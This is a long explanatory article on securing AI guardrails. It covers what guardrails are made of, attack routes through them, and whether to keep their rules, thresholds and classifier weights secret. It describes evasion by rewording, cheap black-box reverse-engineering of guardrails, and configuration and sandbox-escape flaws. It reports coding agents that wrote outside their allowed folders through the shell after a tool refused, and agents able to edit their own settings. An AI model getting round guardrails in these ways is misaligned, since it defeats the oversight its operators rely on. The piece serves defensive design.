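# Concealing the Internals of Safety Guardrails, and the Security Cost of Adding Features

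## What a guardrail is made of and how it can be reprogrammed

In AI engineering, a guardrail is a component outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Unlike safety training, it does not change the model, which suits a company that rents a model from a provider and cannot retrain it. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early formal definition of a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, such as a model's input and output, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce the risk they carry. Vendors define a guardrail by its parts. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, it is a named collection of controls, each of which specifies a risk to detect, the points at which to scan for it, and the action to take. A single check can be very simple. In a September 2026 tutorial, Rob Geada of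 Red Hat counts any function that returns a yes or no about a piece of text, even one that only tests whether the text is longer than 100 characters.

A guardrail is also ordinary software. It has configuration files, an administrator's login, stored passwords and suppliers, and an attacker can target any of these. An attacker can write a prompt that gets past the guardrail, change its rules, or break into the server it runs on.

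### One request through a gateway

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can write replies and call tools. The tools let it look up an order, issue a refund and send an email. Every message and tool call passes through a guardrail gateway, a server that the retailer runs between its chat application, the model provider and the tools. Cloudflare's *Guardrails* is a commercial service with the same design. LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, a manual, describes an open-source gateway in enough detail to follow a request from end to end.

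A shopper writes that a kettle arrived cracked, asks for a refund and pastes in a card number. The gateway runs the message through the two input checks that the retailer has switched on. One masks card numbers, and the other scans for prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. After both checks finish, the gateway forwards the masked message to the model provider under the retailer's own key. LiteLLM can also run a check alongside the model call, in which case the gateway holds back the model's response until the check finishes.

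The model proposes a £40 refund on the order. LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails* covers this stage (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools). The gateway checks the details of the tool call before the refund system receives them. It also checks whatever the tool returns before the model reads it, because a returned document can contain hostile instructions just as a shopper's message can. When a check blocks a tool call, LiteLLM by default returns an error to the model in place of the result. The error shows the model that the call was blocked, so it may try another approach, unless the retailer has set the gateway to fail the whole request.

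The reply to the shopper goes through an output check. Each check returns a verdict, usually allow, mask or block. Microsoft also lets a guardrail on a model only annotate, meaning that it flags the content but lets it through. Microsoft's guardrails on agents must block flagged content as well. The gateway logs each verdict with the check's name and how long it took. The checks can be fast. On Geada's own machine, a keyword check took about 12 milliseconds and a small classifier about 90.

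### The internals and where they live

A guardrail's internals are everything that determines its decisions. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Library Configuration Overview*, the guide to a widely documented open-source toolkit, assigns each of them a named file, and LiteLLM's layout is similar. Credentials don't affect the decisions, but they belong in the same inventory because they are stored with the internals and a thief would want them most.

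| Internal | What it fixes | Where it usually lives |
|---|---|---|
| Code | How the checks run | The installed package, plus the company's own Python files for custom checks and start-up |
| Rules | Forbidden patterns, permitted conversation paths | The main configuration file, or separate rule files in the same folder |
| Prompts | Instructions to any model that acts as a judge | A prompts file, or the main configuration file |
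| Thresholds | How confident a detector must be before its finding counts | Next to the rule, in the configuration file |
| Classifier weights | What a trained detector recognises | A public model hub and a local copy, or a vendor's servers |
| Settings | Which checks run, at which stage, for whom, and whether they block | The configuration file, or a database behind the administrator's dashboard |
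| Credentials | Access to the model provider and to outside checking services | Environment variables on the server, which the configuration file refers to by name |

Few of these places are well protected. The server downloads Geada's 750-megabyte classifier from Hugging Face, a public hub, when the first prompt arrives, and an attacker can download the same file. In a cluster deployment, Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* puts the rules in a ConfigMap, a plain-text settings object that anyone with the right cluster permission can edit.

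Settings deserve more suspicion than they tend to get, because a small change to them can cancel the effect of everything else in the table while leaving the rules, weights and thresholds as they were. LiteLLM has a mode in which a check scans traffic and records its verdict but never blocks anything, and changing one word in the configuration switches a check from enforcement to that mode. On Microsoft's platform, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on the agent's underlying model. If the agent's guardrail has no control for violent content in tool calls, the platform doesn't scan tool calls for it, however strict the model's own guardrail is.

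### Evasion, reprogramming and entry

Evasion means getting a forbidden input, output or action past a guardrail without changing the guardrail. In Geada's tutorial, a set of 35 keyword patterns caught the obvious attacks but missed all four reworded ones. The patterns also blocked four innocent questions, including one from someone who wanted to turn off a webcam filter. Geada then replaced the patterns with the trained classifier, which judged 12 of 13 prompts correctly. Thirteen hand-picked prompts are only a demonstration, but the way to reduce evasion is clearly to recognise more of what attackers write.

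Reprogramming means changing the guardrail's rules, settings or code so that it stops doing its job. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-35029 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, any logged-in user could change the configuration of the LiteLLM gateway before version 1.83.0, although only administrators were meant to. At the retailer, a call-centre trainee with an ordinary login could have changed the refund check so that it only kept a record and blocked nothing. Reprogramming also lasts longer than evasion, which an attacker has to repeat for each request. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, points out that a changed configuration outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares it.

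Entry means using the guardrail software to get into the system around it. LiteLLM has a feature that lets administrators try out custom guardrail code. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026), code submitted there could escape its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to confine it, and run with full administrator rights inside the default container. In the default set-up, an attacker needed an administrator's credential to reach the feature, which considerably limits who could attack this way. But an attacker who took over the retailer's gateway could steal its key to the model provider, read every conversation and reach the refund system, all while the guardrail kept blocking prompts correctly.

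One incident can combine these failures. The LiteLLM configuration flaw also let an attacker run code on the server, and an attacker who controls the server can generally rewrite the rules. But each failure needs its own fix. LiteLLM's developers fixed the configuration flaw by requiring the administrator role, according to Docker's *CVE-2026-35029*. That doesn't stop reworded prompts or secure the sandbox, which only administrators could reach anyway. The developers also replaced their home-made sandbox with an existing library, RestrictedPython, according to OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source packages. But a better sandbox doesn't limit who can edit the settings. Geada's classifier improves on keywords, but it catches nothing if someone has switched it off.

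The reason lies in what each attack requires. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's capabilities. An attacker can evade a classifier by controlling its inputs or submitting queries, but needs control of its training data, parameters or source code to corrupt it. The taxonomy leaves attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity. That division is sensible for a research field, but if a company has one team testing prompts and another patching servers, neither may take responsibility for the guardrail's settings page.

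### Who might attack, and what they can already touch

The shopper is the outside user and has the least to work with. A shopper can write messages, read replies, and tell a refusal from an answer. Sometimes a refusal reveals more. LiteLLM's sample error for a blocked request names the company that supplied the check and the kind of content it found, and the shopper will see this if the retailer's application passes it along. NIST calls attacks from this position black-box attacks and considers them the most practical, because they need only the interfaces open for normal use. An attacker may also try to disrupt the system rather than get something through. *ConfGuard*, a 2026 design for guarding AI agents that schedule machine maintenance, assumes that an attacker who cannot flip a decision may instead prevent useful work by forcing the agent to stop and escalate.

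Staff at the retailer, which is the guardrail vendor's customer, start with much more access. A developer with a key to the LiteLLM gateway can read the list of guardrails and their adjustable parameters, choose extra checks for a given request, and ask for a record of which checks ran, with any matched words blanked out. Checks that an administrator has marked as always on will run even if the developer asks for an empty list, but the setting that stops a team from switching guardrails off is only available in the paid edition. Administrators can change nearly everything. Staff might loosen a rule out of malice, but that is probably not the most common motive. A developer might also do it because false alarms are holding up a release.

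The agent is a more unusual case because it is what the guardrail guards. It reads every message, tool result and error that the gateway lets through, and it writes replies and tool calls. The retailer's agent has no tool that touches the gateway. Coding agents have had more access. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) disclosed that crafted instructions could make its Kiro coding tool write to files that control what runs later. NIST's *CVE-2026-25722 Detail* describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code that let hostile text in the agent's context cause changes to a protected settings folder without the user's confirmation. Both companies have fixed these flaws. A customer-service agent could gain similar access through a tool that seems harmless. NVIDIA's toolkit keeps the help documents that a model consults in the same configuration folder as the rules, so a tool that let the agent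 correct help articles there could also let it change the rules if its permissions were set carelessly.

Hostile text steered the agent in those cases. An agent might also act on its own, for example because a block prevents it from completing its task. A more worrying possibility is that tampering during development could leave a model with hidden objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes this seriously but adds that nobody has established its feasibility in practice. The cause matters less to the retailer than the agent's permissions, because the agent can write to the same places in every case.

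Suppliers write the guardrail's code and train its classifiers before the retailer runs them. A supplier that hosts a checking service also reads every message the gateway sends it and returns the verdict. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, an open-source guardrail library, on the public registry for Python packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) describes a program that steals credentials and then spreads to every other package it can reach. According to OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), researchers spotted the malicious version within about two hours, and anyone who installed it should treat the machine as potentially compromised and replace every credential on it.

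### Three design questions

The retailer therefore has to decide which of the gateway's internals are worth hiding before it writes any rules. Staff, suppliers and the agent can each read some of them already, and keeping the rest secret takes effort. Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule from cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is known.

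*ConfGuard* (2026) adopts the standard assumption that a reference monitor, a checker that every action must pass through, "must be outside the attacker's reach or it protects nothing". There are four kinds of attacker, each starting from a different place, so the design has to specify which parts of the gateway each should be unable to reach.

The retailer also has to decide which features to leave out. Administrators reasonably want to try a new rule before deploying it, but the feature LiteLLM built for this opened a path to the whole server. Any feature that accepts or returns data adds to the attack surface, which is all the routes an attacker can use to send data into a system or get data out. How much exposure is a convenience worth, and can the retailer estimate that exposure before building the feature?

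## Deciding which internals to keep secret

A retailer can keep its keyword patterns, thresholds and judge prompts secret with little effort or expense, and most companies would do so without much thought. People have long disagreed about whether this kind of secrecy makes a system safer. Security engineers call it "security through obscurity" when a system's owner relies on attackers not knowing how the system works, and they usually mean it as a criticism. But they developed that criticism for ciphers, and guardrails differ from ciphers in ways that favour some secrecy.

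### The objection and its limits

In January 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for any cipher that an army means to use for years. The second, which became famous, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, code dictionaries and machines. He did not object to hiding the key, which, under his third requirement, correspondents must be able to change at will.

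He was largely concerned with how many people hold a secret. The French army of his day used a code dictionary. If the army issued it widely, any battle might expose it, however honest the clerks were. Otherwise, only the commanders-in-chief could write to each other in secret. He recalled a Spaniard who stole the French commander Suchet's cipher during the war in Spain and used it to help recapture two towns. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy.

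The mathematician Claude Shannon made this a working assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* in 1949: "the enemy knows the system being used". The enemy knows every transformation the cipher could apply and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon expected readers to call this unrealistic, since a codebreaker often starts out knowing much less. He replied that his definition could cover such cases. If the enemy can't tell which of three ciphers the sender used, the choice of cipher is part of the key. He also thought the assumption realistic in the long run, because "one must expect his system to be found out eventually", as later happened with TriStation, an industrial safety controller's undocumented protocol that attackers worked out.

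Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a page of which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *CSE 127*, for a university course. Under their principle of open design, a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it before trusting it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. According to a footnote, some people disagreed, mainly those used to military security. They accepted that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance but still wanted to hide the design, because of the advantage of "significantly raising the price of penetration, especially the risk of detection".

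Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede much the same point in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They call it technically correct that if a company builds in the best protections available and keeps them secret, an attacker may well have a harder time, because the attacker must first find out how the system works. But they give two reasons against relying on this intuition.

Obscurity is a poor main defence and gives a guardrail's owner a false sense of security, because hiding a flaw doesn't fix it. Geada's keyword patterns would have missed the reworded attacks even if nobody outside Red Hat had seen the list.

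Secrecy also has side effects that weaken a system over time. Fewer people examine it, and those who do find a flaw may have no safe way to report it. Hall and colleagues note that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws. Their main example of the benefits of scrutiny is anonymised data. Around the 2000s, organisations released film-viewing histories, search logs and other records in the belief that removing names protected people. Some experts already doubted this, but practice changed only after researchers publicly re-identified people in the data.

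Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caution that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly. Thousands of companies may depend on a popular guardrail library, so somebody has a reason to read it, but hardly anyone will volunteer to review one retailer's refund rules. A small operator therefore gains less from publishing everything than the general argument for openness suggests, and paying a reviewer is probably a better way to get the same scrutiny.

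Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should build a system as though the enemy already has the design. Designers who follow it can still decide what to release and to whom, because the principle doesn't require publication.

### Where a classifier differs from a cipher

A cipher keeps its secret in a key, a short random string that a computer can replace in a fraction of a second. A learned classifier, a detector trained on examples, has no such key. Shannon mentions a degenerate cipher with only one possible key, which has no secrecy because the codebreaker and the intended reader hold the same information. A guardrail built on a public classifier is in the same position, since an attacker who downloads the classifier can compute every score that the retailer's server will compute.

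If the company trains its own classifier and keeps the weights private, the whole weights file acts as the key. It makes a bad key because it may be hundreds of megabytes, every server that runs the check needs a copy, and replacing it means training a new classifier. Unlike a new cipher key, which is unrelated to the old one, a new classifier trained on mostly the same examples will also share many of the original's mistakes.

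A bigger difference is that nobody can list in advance the inputs a classifier will get wrong, whereas a cipher's designer can state what an attacker must do to break the cipher, and can at least list the assumptions behind that statement. Testing a classifier gives only an error rate. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a block rate of 99.7% on 10,000 disguised harmful requests. About 30 therefore got through, and the rate is little evidence of how the classifier would handle requests nobody has thought of.

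Secrecy does more for a classifier than for a good cipher. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can search for its errors on a private machine, without the defender seeing. In *OpenAI's new safety tools*, an article for Fortune, Nolan (2025) describes attackers using software to try hundreds of thousands of prompts until one works. Without the weights, the attacker has to send the prompts to the live service, which costs money and leaves a record. The military dissenters had this risk of detection in mind in 1975. The protection is only partial, because some prompts that researchers developed against open models have also worked against closed ones.

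Publishing a flaw also helps less when nobody can fix it properly. Security researchers publish flaws partly so that developers will fix them, and developers can usually fix a faulty login page for good. Retraining a classifier on a known attack makes that attack less likely to work again but seldom rules out every variation. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security, because vulnerabilities in AI and in biosecurity are hard to fix.

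They also identify a problem that, as far as they know, has no good analogue in security research. Many AI systems, including their guardrails, rely on a metric that stands in for what the designers want, and people start to game the metric once they know it. Suppose the retailer's gateway sends any refund above £50 to a human. A fraudster who knows this will ask for £49. The check can work as designed and still become less useful because its details are public. But Hall and colleagues also warn that a reviewer who sees the system without its metrics will probably misunderstand it. The risk of gaming seems the strongest reason to keep part of a guardrail private. It applies only to the cut-offs and criteria that a person could aim for, so it gives no reason to hide the design from a reviewer.

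### Three tests for each internal

Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an encyclopedia entry, draws a general rule from the second and third of the 1883 requirements. Every secret is a potential source of breakage, so a system should have few of them and they should be easy to replace. That rule supplies two tests for sorting a guardrail's internals, and the demand that a system survive capture supplies another. For each item in the inventory, the retailer can imagine that it appeared on a public website this morning and ask:

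1. How soon could we replace it with something the attacker doesn't know?
2. How many people and machines have to hold it, counting suppliers, backups and former staff?
3. If we left it unchanged, would the guardrail still do most of its job?

The retailer should ask the last question first, because it separates the items that need strict secrecy from those where secrecy is only a bonus. If protection would fail once an item leaked, the item also needs good answers to the other two questions. A password has them, but a filtering trick that takes months to replace and is known to six contractors does not, so the retailer should redesign the trick rather than guard it more closely. If protection would survive a leak, the retailer can publish the item or keep it private, provided nobody counts the secrecy as a defence.

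The table applies the tests to the retailer's gateway. The times are rough and assume that someone competent is on duty.

| Internal | Time to replace after a leak | Who must hold it | Does protection survive its loss? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Minutes, if staff have rehearsed it | The gateway and one or two administrators | No. A stolen key works until someone revokes it | Keep strictly secret and replace regularly |
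| Thresholds | Minutes to change, hours to retest for false alarms | The gateway and the staff who tune it | Mostly. The attacker learns how close to the line to go | Keep private, but expect outsiders to estimate them |
| Blocklists | Minutes to edit, though many entries have no substitute | The gateway, administrators and often a supplier | Only if another check catches rewording | Keep private and never use alone |
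| Prompts | Minutes to edit, hours to retest | The gateway, developers and the host of the judge model | It should. If not, rewrite the prompt | Write as though attackers will read it |
| Classifier weights | Hours to days for a well-equipped laboratory, perhaps weeks for others | Every server that runs the check, or the supplier | Partly. The attacker can search for errors unseen | Keep private if home-made. If downloaded, treat as known |
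| Architecture | Months | Everyone who built or maintains it, including people who have left | It must | Share freely with reviewers. Publishing an outline does little harm |
| Written policy | Weeks, because people have to learn the new one | Everyone it applies to | Yes | Publish |

Credentials are the only items in the table that work like a cipher key. They are also the only ones that don't affect the guardrail's verdicts, so the secrecy of anything that does affect the verdicts deserves less trust than the secrecy of credentials.

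Blocklists are often hard to replace after a leak. The retailer can delete a leaked pattern for card numbers, but its replacement must still recognise the same card numbers. If a list contains the name of an unreleased product or of a customer who has complained, the retailer should also protect it as confidential business information, regardless of how much it contributes to the guardrail.

Developers tend to put things in prompts that don't belong there. For example, a developer in a hurry might tell the judge model to allow any message that contains a particular staff code. That code is then a password that the model's host and every developer on the project can read. The retailer should move the exception into the login system, where an administrator can revoke it. If the prompt leaked after that, an attacker would learn roughly what the judge looks for, which would be a minor problem.

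The written policy may need to be split into a public part and a secret part. Shoppers should be able to read that the agent won't discuss other people's orders or take card numbers in chat. The £50 limit on automatic refunds should be kept secret along with the thresholds, because people who know it could tailor their refund requests to it.

The inventory often omits the name of the guardrail's supplier, which an error message can reveal. If the supplier's classifier is publicly available, an attacker who learns the name can download the weights, however carefully the retailer protects its own copy.

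### How long concealment lasts

Observation wears down even a well-kept secret. Shannon worked out how fast this happens for ciphers. The length of intercepted text at which only one key remains plausible, which he called the unicity distance, is approximately

N ≈ H(K) / D

where H(K) is the logarithm of the number of possible keys and D measures how predictable the language is. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. By his estimate, around 30 letters of ordinary English are enough to settle which one the sender used. An enormous number of possibilities gives little protection if every message rules out most of them.

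A guardrail's verdicts don't obey that formula, but the person who receives them can still learn something about the rules from each one. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (November 2025), Yao, Xia and colleagues approximated the guardrails of three commercial chatbots from outside, with a rule-matching rate above 0.92 and for less than $85 in fees.

The retailer could keep changing its rules, which Yao and colleagues suggest but don't test. If it changed them every 30 days and the attacker had to spend $85 relearning them from scratch each time, the attack would cost about $2.80 a day, or a little over $1,000 a year. Daily changes would raise the attacker's bill to $85 a day, but somebody would have to test a new set of rules every day too.

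The $85 covers only queries, not labour or hardware, and the experiment used a machine with four professional graphics cards. The matching rate comes from a multiple-choice test of ethical values, a quite different task from predicting which wording will get a refund approved. In other tests the copies were clearly worse than the originals. On one set of prompts, a moderation model scored the copy of ChatGPT's guardrail at 0.201 for toxicity, against 0.025 for ChatGPT itself. Because the researchers queried whole chatbots, they were probably imitating the models' own safety training along with any separate guardrail, so a retailer's gateway could be easier or harder to copy.

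Other assumptions overstate the attack's cost. New rules usually resemble old ones, so the attacker can start from last month's copy. Someone who wants a single fraudulent refund doesn't need a copy of the whole guardrail. The $2.80 figure is therefore too unreliable to base a budget on. But even if the true cost were fifty times higher, at $140 a day, it would deter a shopper who wanted £40 for an undamaged kettle but hardly a criminal group that hoped to drain the refund system.

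Each change also takes the defender time and money. Anthropic, which is far better equipped than a retailer, needed 30 to 40 minutes to produce a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, and deployment sometimes added days. If a retailer's engineer spends an afternoon retesting the rules, the wages alone could exceed the attacker's $85. Kerckhoffs disagreed with officers who thought frequent key changes could make up for a weak cipher. He wrote that the ability to change keys was essential but a deceptive advantage, and that an army would be wrong to count on it through the upheavals of a long campaign. Companies also fall behind on scheduled changes, for example because of a holiday or a product launch.

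Changing rules in response to an attack seems a better use of effort than changing them on a schedule. When Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of a test, the success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, though the classifier also raised more false alarms on some harmless biology questions. Scheduled changes aren't based on such information and may only replace one set of errors with another.

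Concealment mostly gives the retailer a chance to notice someone probing the guardrail. Someone who has to learn the rules by trial and error will send many odd messages, perhaps from a few accounts, and Yao and colleagues list monitoring for such patterns as a countermeasure. Hiding the thresholds may give staff days to act if they read the logs and can suspend an account, but it helps very little if nobody reads the logs.

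### What developers publish and what they withhold

Anthropic openly redacted its May 2025 report on safeguards for models that might significantly help people with a basic science background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company says the internal version contains more detail on proprietary company information, information that could help threat actors, and preliminary analyses that are still changing. In an appendix, it adds that the details of the threat models are internal only and that, for confidentiality reasons, it doesn't share how it meets the standard on other companies' platforms.

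The public version still discloses that classifiers check inputs and outputs in real time, that slower and more powerful classifiers review traffic afterwards, and that some vetted customers can use models without the real-time blocking. It also gives block rates, false-alarm rates and the rewards, from $1,500 to $26,000, for finding a general way past the real-time defences. This is close to the sorting in the table, with the architecture public and the detailed criteria private.

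The plan also does not depend on secrecy. Anthropic expects that effective, publicly known methods for getting past the safeguards will sometimes exist, perhaps on one day in every five to ten, or less often, and relies on finding and fixing them quickly. Following Kerckhoffs's principle means making this kind of assumption.

The withheld threat models are harder to judge. Hall and colleagues treat a threat model as part of a system's specification, because users need to know which attacks the system was never meant to stop. Anthropic publishes a summary and admits that protection is weaker where an attacker needs only a little help from the model. A fuller account would let outsiders check whether the company had overlooked something, but it might also list the most promising routes to a weapon. In that case the redaction keeps dangerous knowledge about weapons from spreading, and the argument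 over obscurity in guardrails has little bearing on it. The same reason would not justify a retailer hiding its refund rules.

California has since limited redaction by law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish certain safety documents. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

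Anthropic's report came out before the statute, but its reasons for withholding information can be compared with the grounds the statute allows. Proprietary information and information useful to threat actors fit those grounds fairly easily. There is no obvious ground for withholding an analysis merely because it is preliminary. The trade-secret ground is broad and has nothing to do with safety. A developer could use it to withhold a threshold that wouldn't help an attacker but would be embarrassing for a competitor to see. Readers need the description of each redaction to tell these cases apart.

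In late October 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released two guardrail classifiers, called gpt-oss-safeguard, for anyone to download. Meta and Google had already released Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which Yao and colleagues used to score their results. OpenAI's models differ, Nolan explains, because they read a written policy and apply it to new content. A company that changes its policy can therefore edit the document instead of collecting new examples and retraining, as it would have to with a conventional classifier.

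This resembles the separation that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted, with a public mechanism and a private, easily changed policy in place of the key, but it differs in two ways. An attacker can guess most of a policy, because it is written in ordinary language for ordinary purposes, whereas nobody can guess a random key. An attacker may also be able to defeat the mechanism without knowing the policy, and changing the policy would not fix a flaw that allows this. Nolan reports that access to the weights makes it easier to write prompts that trick the classifier into disregarding whatever policy it has.

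David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Montreal research institute Mila, made the same criticism to Nolan. He said that publication could help attackers as well as defenders and would make it easier to develop ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards. Other experts feared that the release would give companies a false sense of security, which is what critics usually say about secrecy.

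Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that there might be "short-term pain" but expected shared defences to become harder to circumvent in the long run. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubted that secrecy was achieving much. He and his colleagues had recently stumbled on a method that got past every major developer's safeguards about 95% of the time. He argued that if determined attackers will succeed anyway, it is useful to give developers a tool that stops less determined ones.

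Trager's argument holds for the retailer only until somebody posts a working prompt on a forum, because any casual shopper can then paste it in. Mavroudis's argument depends on improvements reaching the people who run the software. A company that downloaded the weights in 2025 and never replaced them doesn't benefit from later research, but attackers do. So Krueger is probably right about the downside of publication, but a retailer that can't train its own classifier may still be better off with a public one, as long as it keeps the model up to date and sets strict refund limits that apply even when the classifier fails.

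### What the public, auditors and regulators see

A company can give each audience the parts of a guardrail's internals it needs, an approach known as tiered disclosure, though most of these disputes treat disclosure as a choice between publishing and hiding. Security researchers adopted a similar compromise for software flaws some time ago. In coordinated disclosure, as Hall and colleagues describe it, the finder of a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay that leaves time for a fix.

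The public needs to know what the guardrail forbids, what data it sends to suppliers and how to challenge a wrong decision. Shoppers whose refunds are blocked need a person to contact more than they need to know the guardrail's threshold. The retailer can publish its error rates if it says what it tested and when. A researcher who finds a flaw needs an address to report it to and a promise that the retailer won't sue over honest research.

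Auditors need much more, including the rules, prompts, thresholds, change history and a sample of the logs. They also need a working copy of the guardrail that they can attack with full knowledge of the design. They don't need live credentials, because the test copy can have its own. If the retailer believes that showing the rules to an auditor would endanger the guardrail, the rules have failed the third test and need more than a confidentiality agreement. Every auditor who takes files away adds to the number of people and machines that hold them, so it makes sense to have auditors work on the retailer's own machines.

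A regulator has to judge whether the company's account is true, especially after something goes wrong. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, and developers report critical safety incidents to the same office. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so developers can be franker in them than in published documents. The office doesn't automatically receive every prompt and threshold. The five-year retention rule presumably exists so that an investigator with grounds to demand the full text can still get it. The retailer falls outside this law, but it could easily do the same by keeping an unredacted copy of whatever it publishes about its guardrail.

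The weakness of tiered disclosure is that the public has to trust people who have seen things it can't, and the company usually pays the auditor. It would help if the auditor published a short statement of which internals it examined, which ones the company withheld, and whether it was free to choose the tests.

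## Separating the backend from the interface

Marking a threshold as private doesn't protect it if the chat application can open the file that holds it. The retailer has to split the guardrail into a backend, which holds the rules and produces the verdict, and an interface, through which shoppers, applications and the agent send data and get replies. Engineers have had a test for this kind of split since 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

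### The reference monitor

The Air Force had mostly protected its computers by keeping outsiders away and clearing everyone inside to the highest level. That doesn't help against a hostile user who has a legitimate account and can write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must be tamperproof and must run on every attempt. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

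Anderson used these requirements to reject GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system did something on the program's behalf, such as reading a file. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times.

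Anderson counts any program that may skip the monitor as part of the security mechanism, so it has to meet the same standard. Suppose the retailer has a nightly job that summarises complaints by calling the model directly with its own key. The retailer must then either secure that job as carefully as the guardrail or send its traffic through the guardrail.

### How an AI guardrail measures up

Security engineers call the requirement that a guardrail run every time "complete mediation". Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, apply it to AI agents and stress that a system must check each attempt, not only the first. A guardrail often falls short because it covers one route to an action and misses another. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three command-line coding agents, including Google's Gemini CLI, whose file tool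 refused to write outside the project folder. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used the command shell to write a file there, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

A guardrail can also run every time but check only part of the traffic. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes guardrails that check the text of the latest message and don't receive earlier turns or the contents of tool calls. At the retailer, such a guardrail would check the complaint about the kettle but not the £40 refund.

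Whether a guardrail is tamperproof depends on where it keeps its rules and records. In their least restrictive mode, all three coding agents could write to their own settings files. Li and colleagues also found that OpenAI's Codex CLI stores its reviewing model's verdicts in a file that the agent can write to. Running a guardrail under a separate account, whose files the agent can't change, can make it tamperproof against the agent, but doesn't settle which staff may edit the rules.

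Nobody can fully verify a learned classifier, partly because of its size. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) mentions an effort to shrink a guard model from 7 billion parameters to 67 million, and even the small version has over 200 times as many parameters as GCOS III had instructions. The comparison is a little unfair, since the program that does the arithmetic on those parameters is short enough for an engineer to check. But correct arithmetic doesn't guarantee correct verdicts, and there is no complete definition of a hostile message to test them against. Li and colleagues therefore give only partial credit for verifiability to any monitor whose correctness depends on a model.

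Engineers can verify fixed rules. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine for agents that use a command line, verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Shell commands made this harder because their effects are often unclear from their text. The retailer has an easier task because a refund request states an order number and an amount. A few lines of ordinary code can confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in shopper, that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid, and that anything above £50 goes to a human. A careful colleague could check those lines in an afternoon. The classifier can then add protection without being the refund system's only defence against a clever message.

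Production gateways are much bigger than that. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which more than 12,000 developers at PayPal reach over 100 models. Its services contain about 45,000 lines of Go and 7,000 of Rust, not counting Envoy, the open-source proxy underneath. A system that size can't be tested completely. PayPal's engineers instead keep the access and spending decisions in separate policy files. The gateway gathers the facts, the policy returns a decision, and the gateway carries it out. A reviewer can test the policy on its own but still has to trust the code that gathers the facts.

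### Four places to put a guardrail

Where a guardrail is placed determines how far it can meet the first two requirements. In the table, "guarded party" means the agent and the application that runs it.

| Placement | What the guarded party can read | What it can write | How it can skip the guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the model's own prompt | Every rule | Text in the same input, which may override the rules | The model doesn't follow the instructions |
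| Library inside the application | Any rule, key or record open to the application's account | Any of those files that the account can change | Code calls the model without calling the library |
| Separate gateway process | Replies only, if the gateway has its own account | Requests only, unless it gets an administrator's login | A direct connection to the model or a tool, if one remains |
| Service run by another organisation | Replies only | Requests, and any options the customer's account controls | The application doesn't call the service, or ignores its answer |

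Instructions in the prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements, according to Li and colleagues. The model receives the rules and the shopper's message as one stream of text and may follow either. The retailer shouldn't count such instructions as a guardrail, but it should still write them, because an agent given the refund policy will make fewer requests that the guardrail has to refuse.

A library is safer than the table suggests for an agent that can only look up orders, issue refunds and send emails, because none of those tools can open a Python file, whatever the shopper writes. The risk grows when a developer adds a tool that runs code or edits files, since the agent then acts with the application's permissions. A library also protects only the parts of the application that call it.

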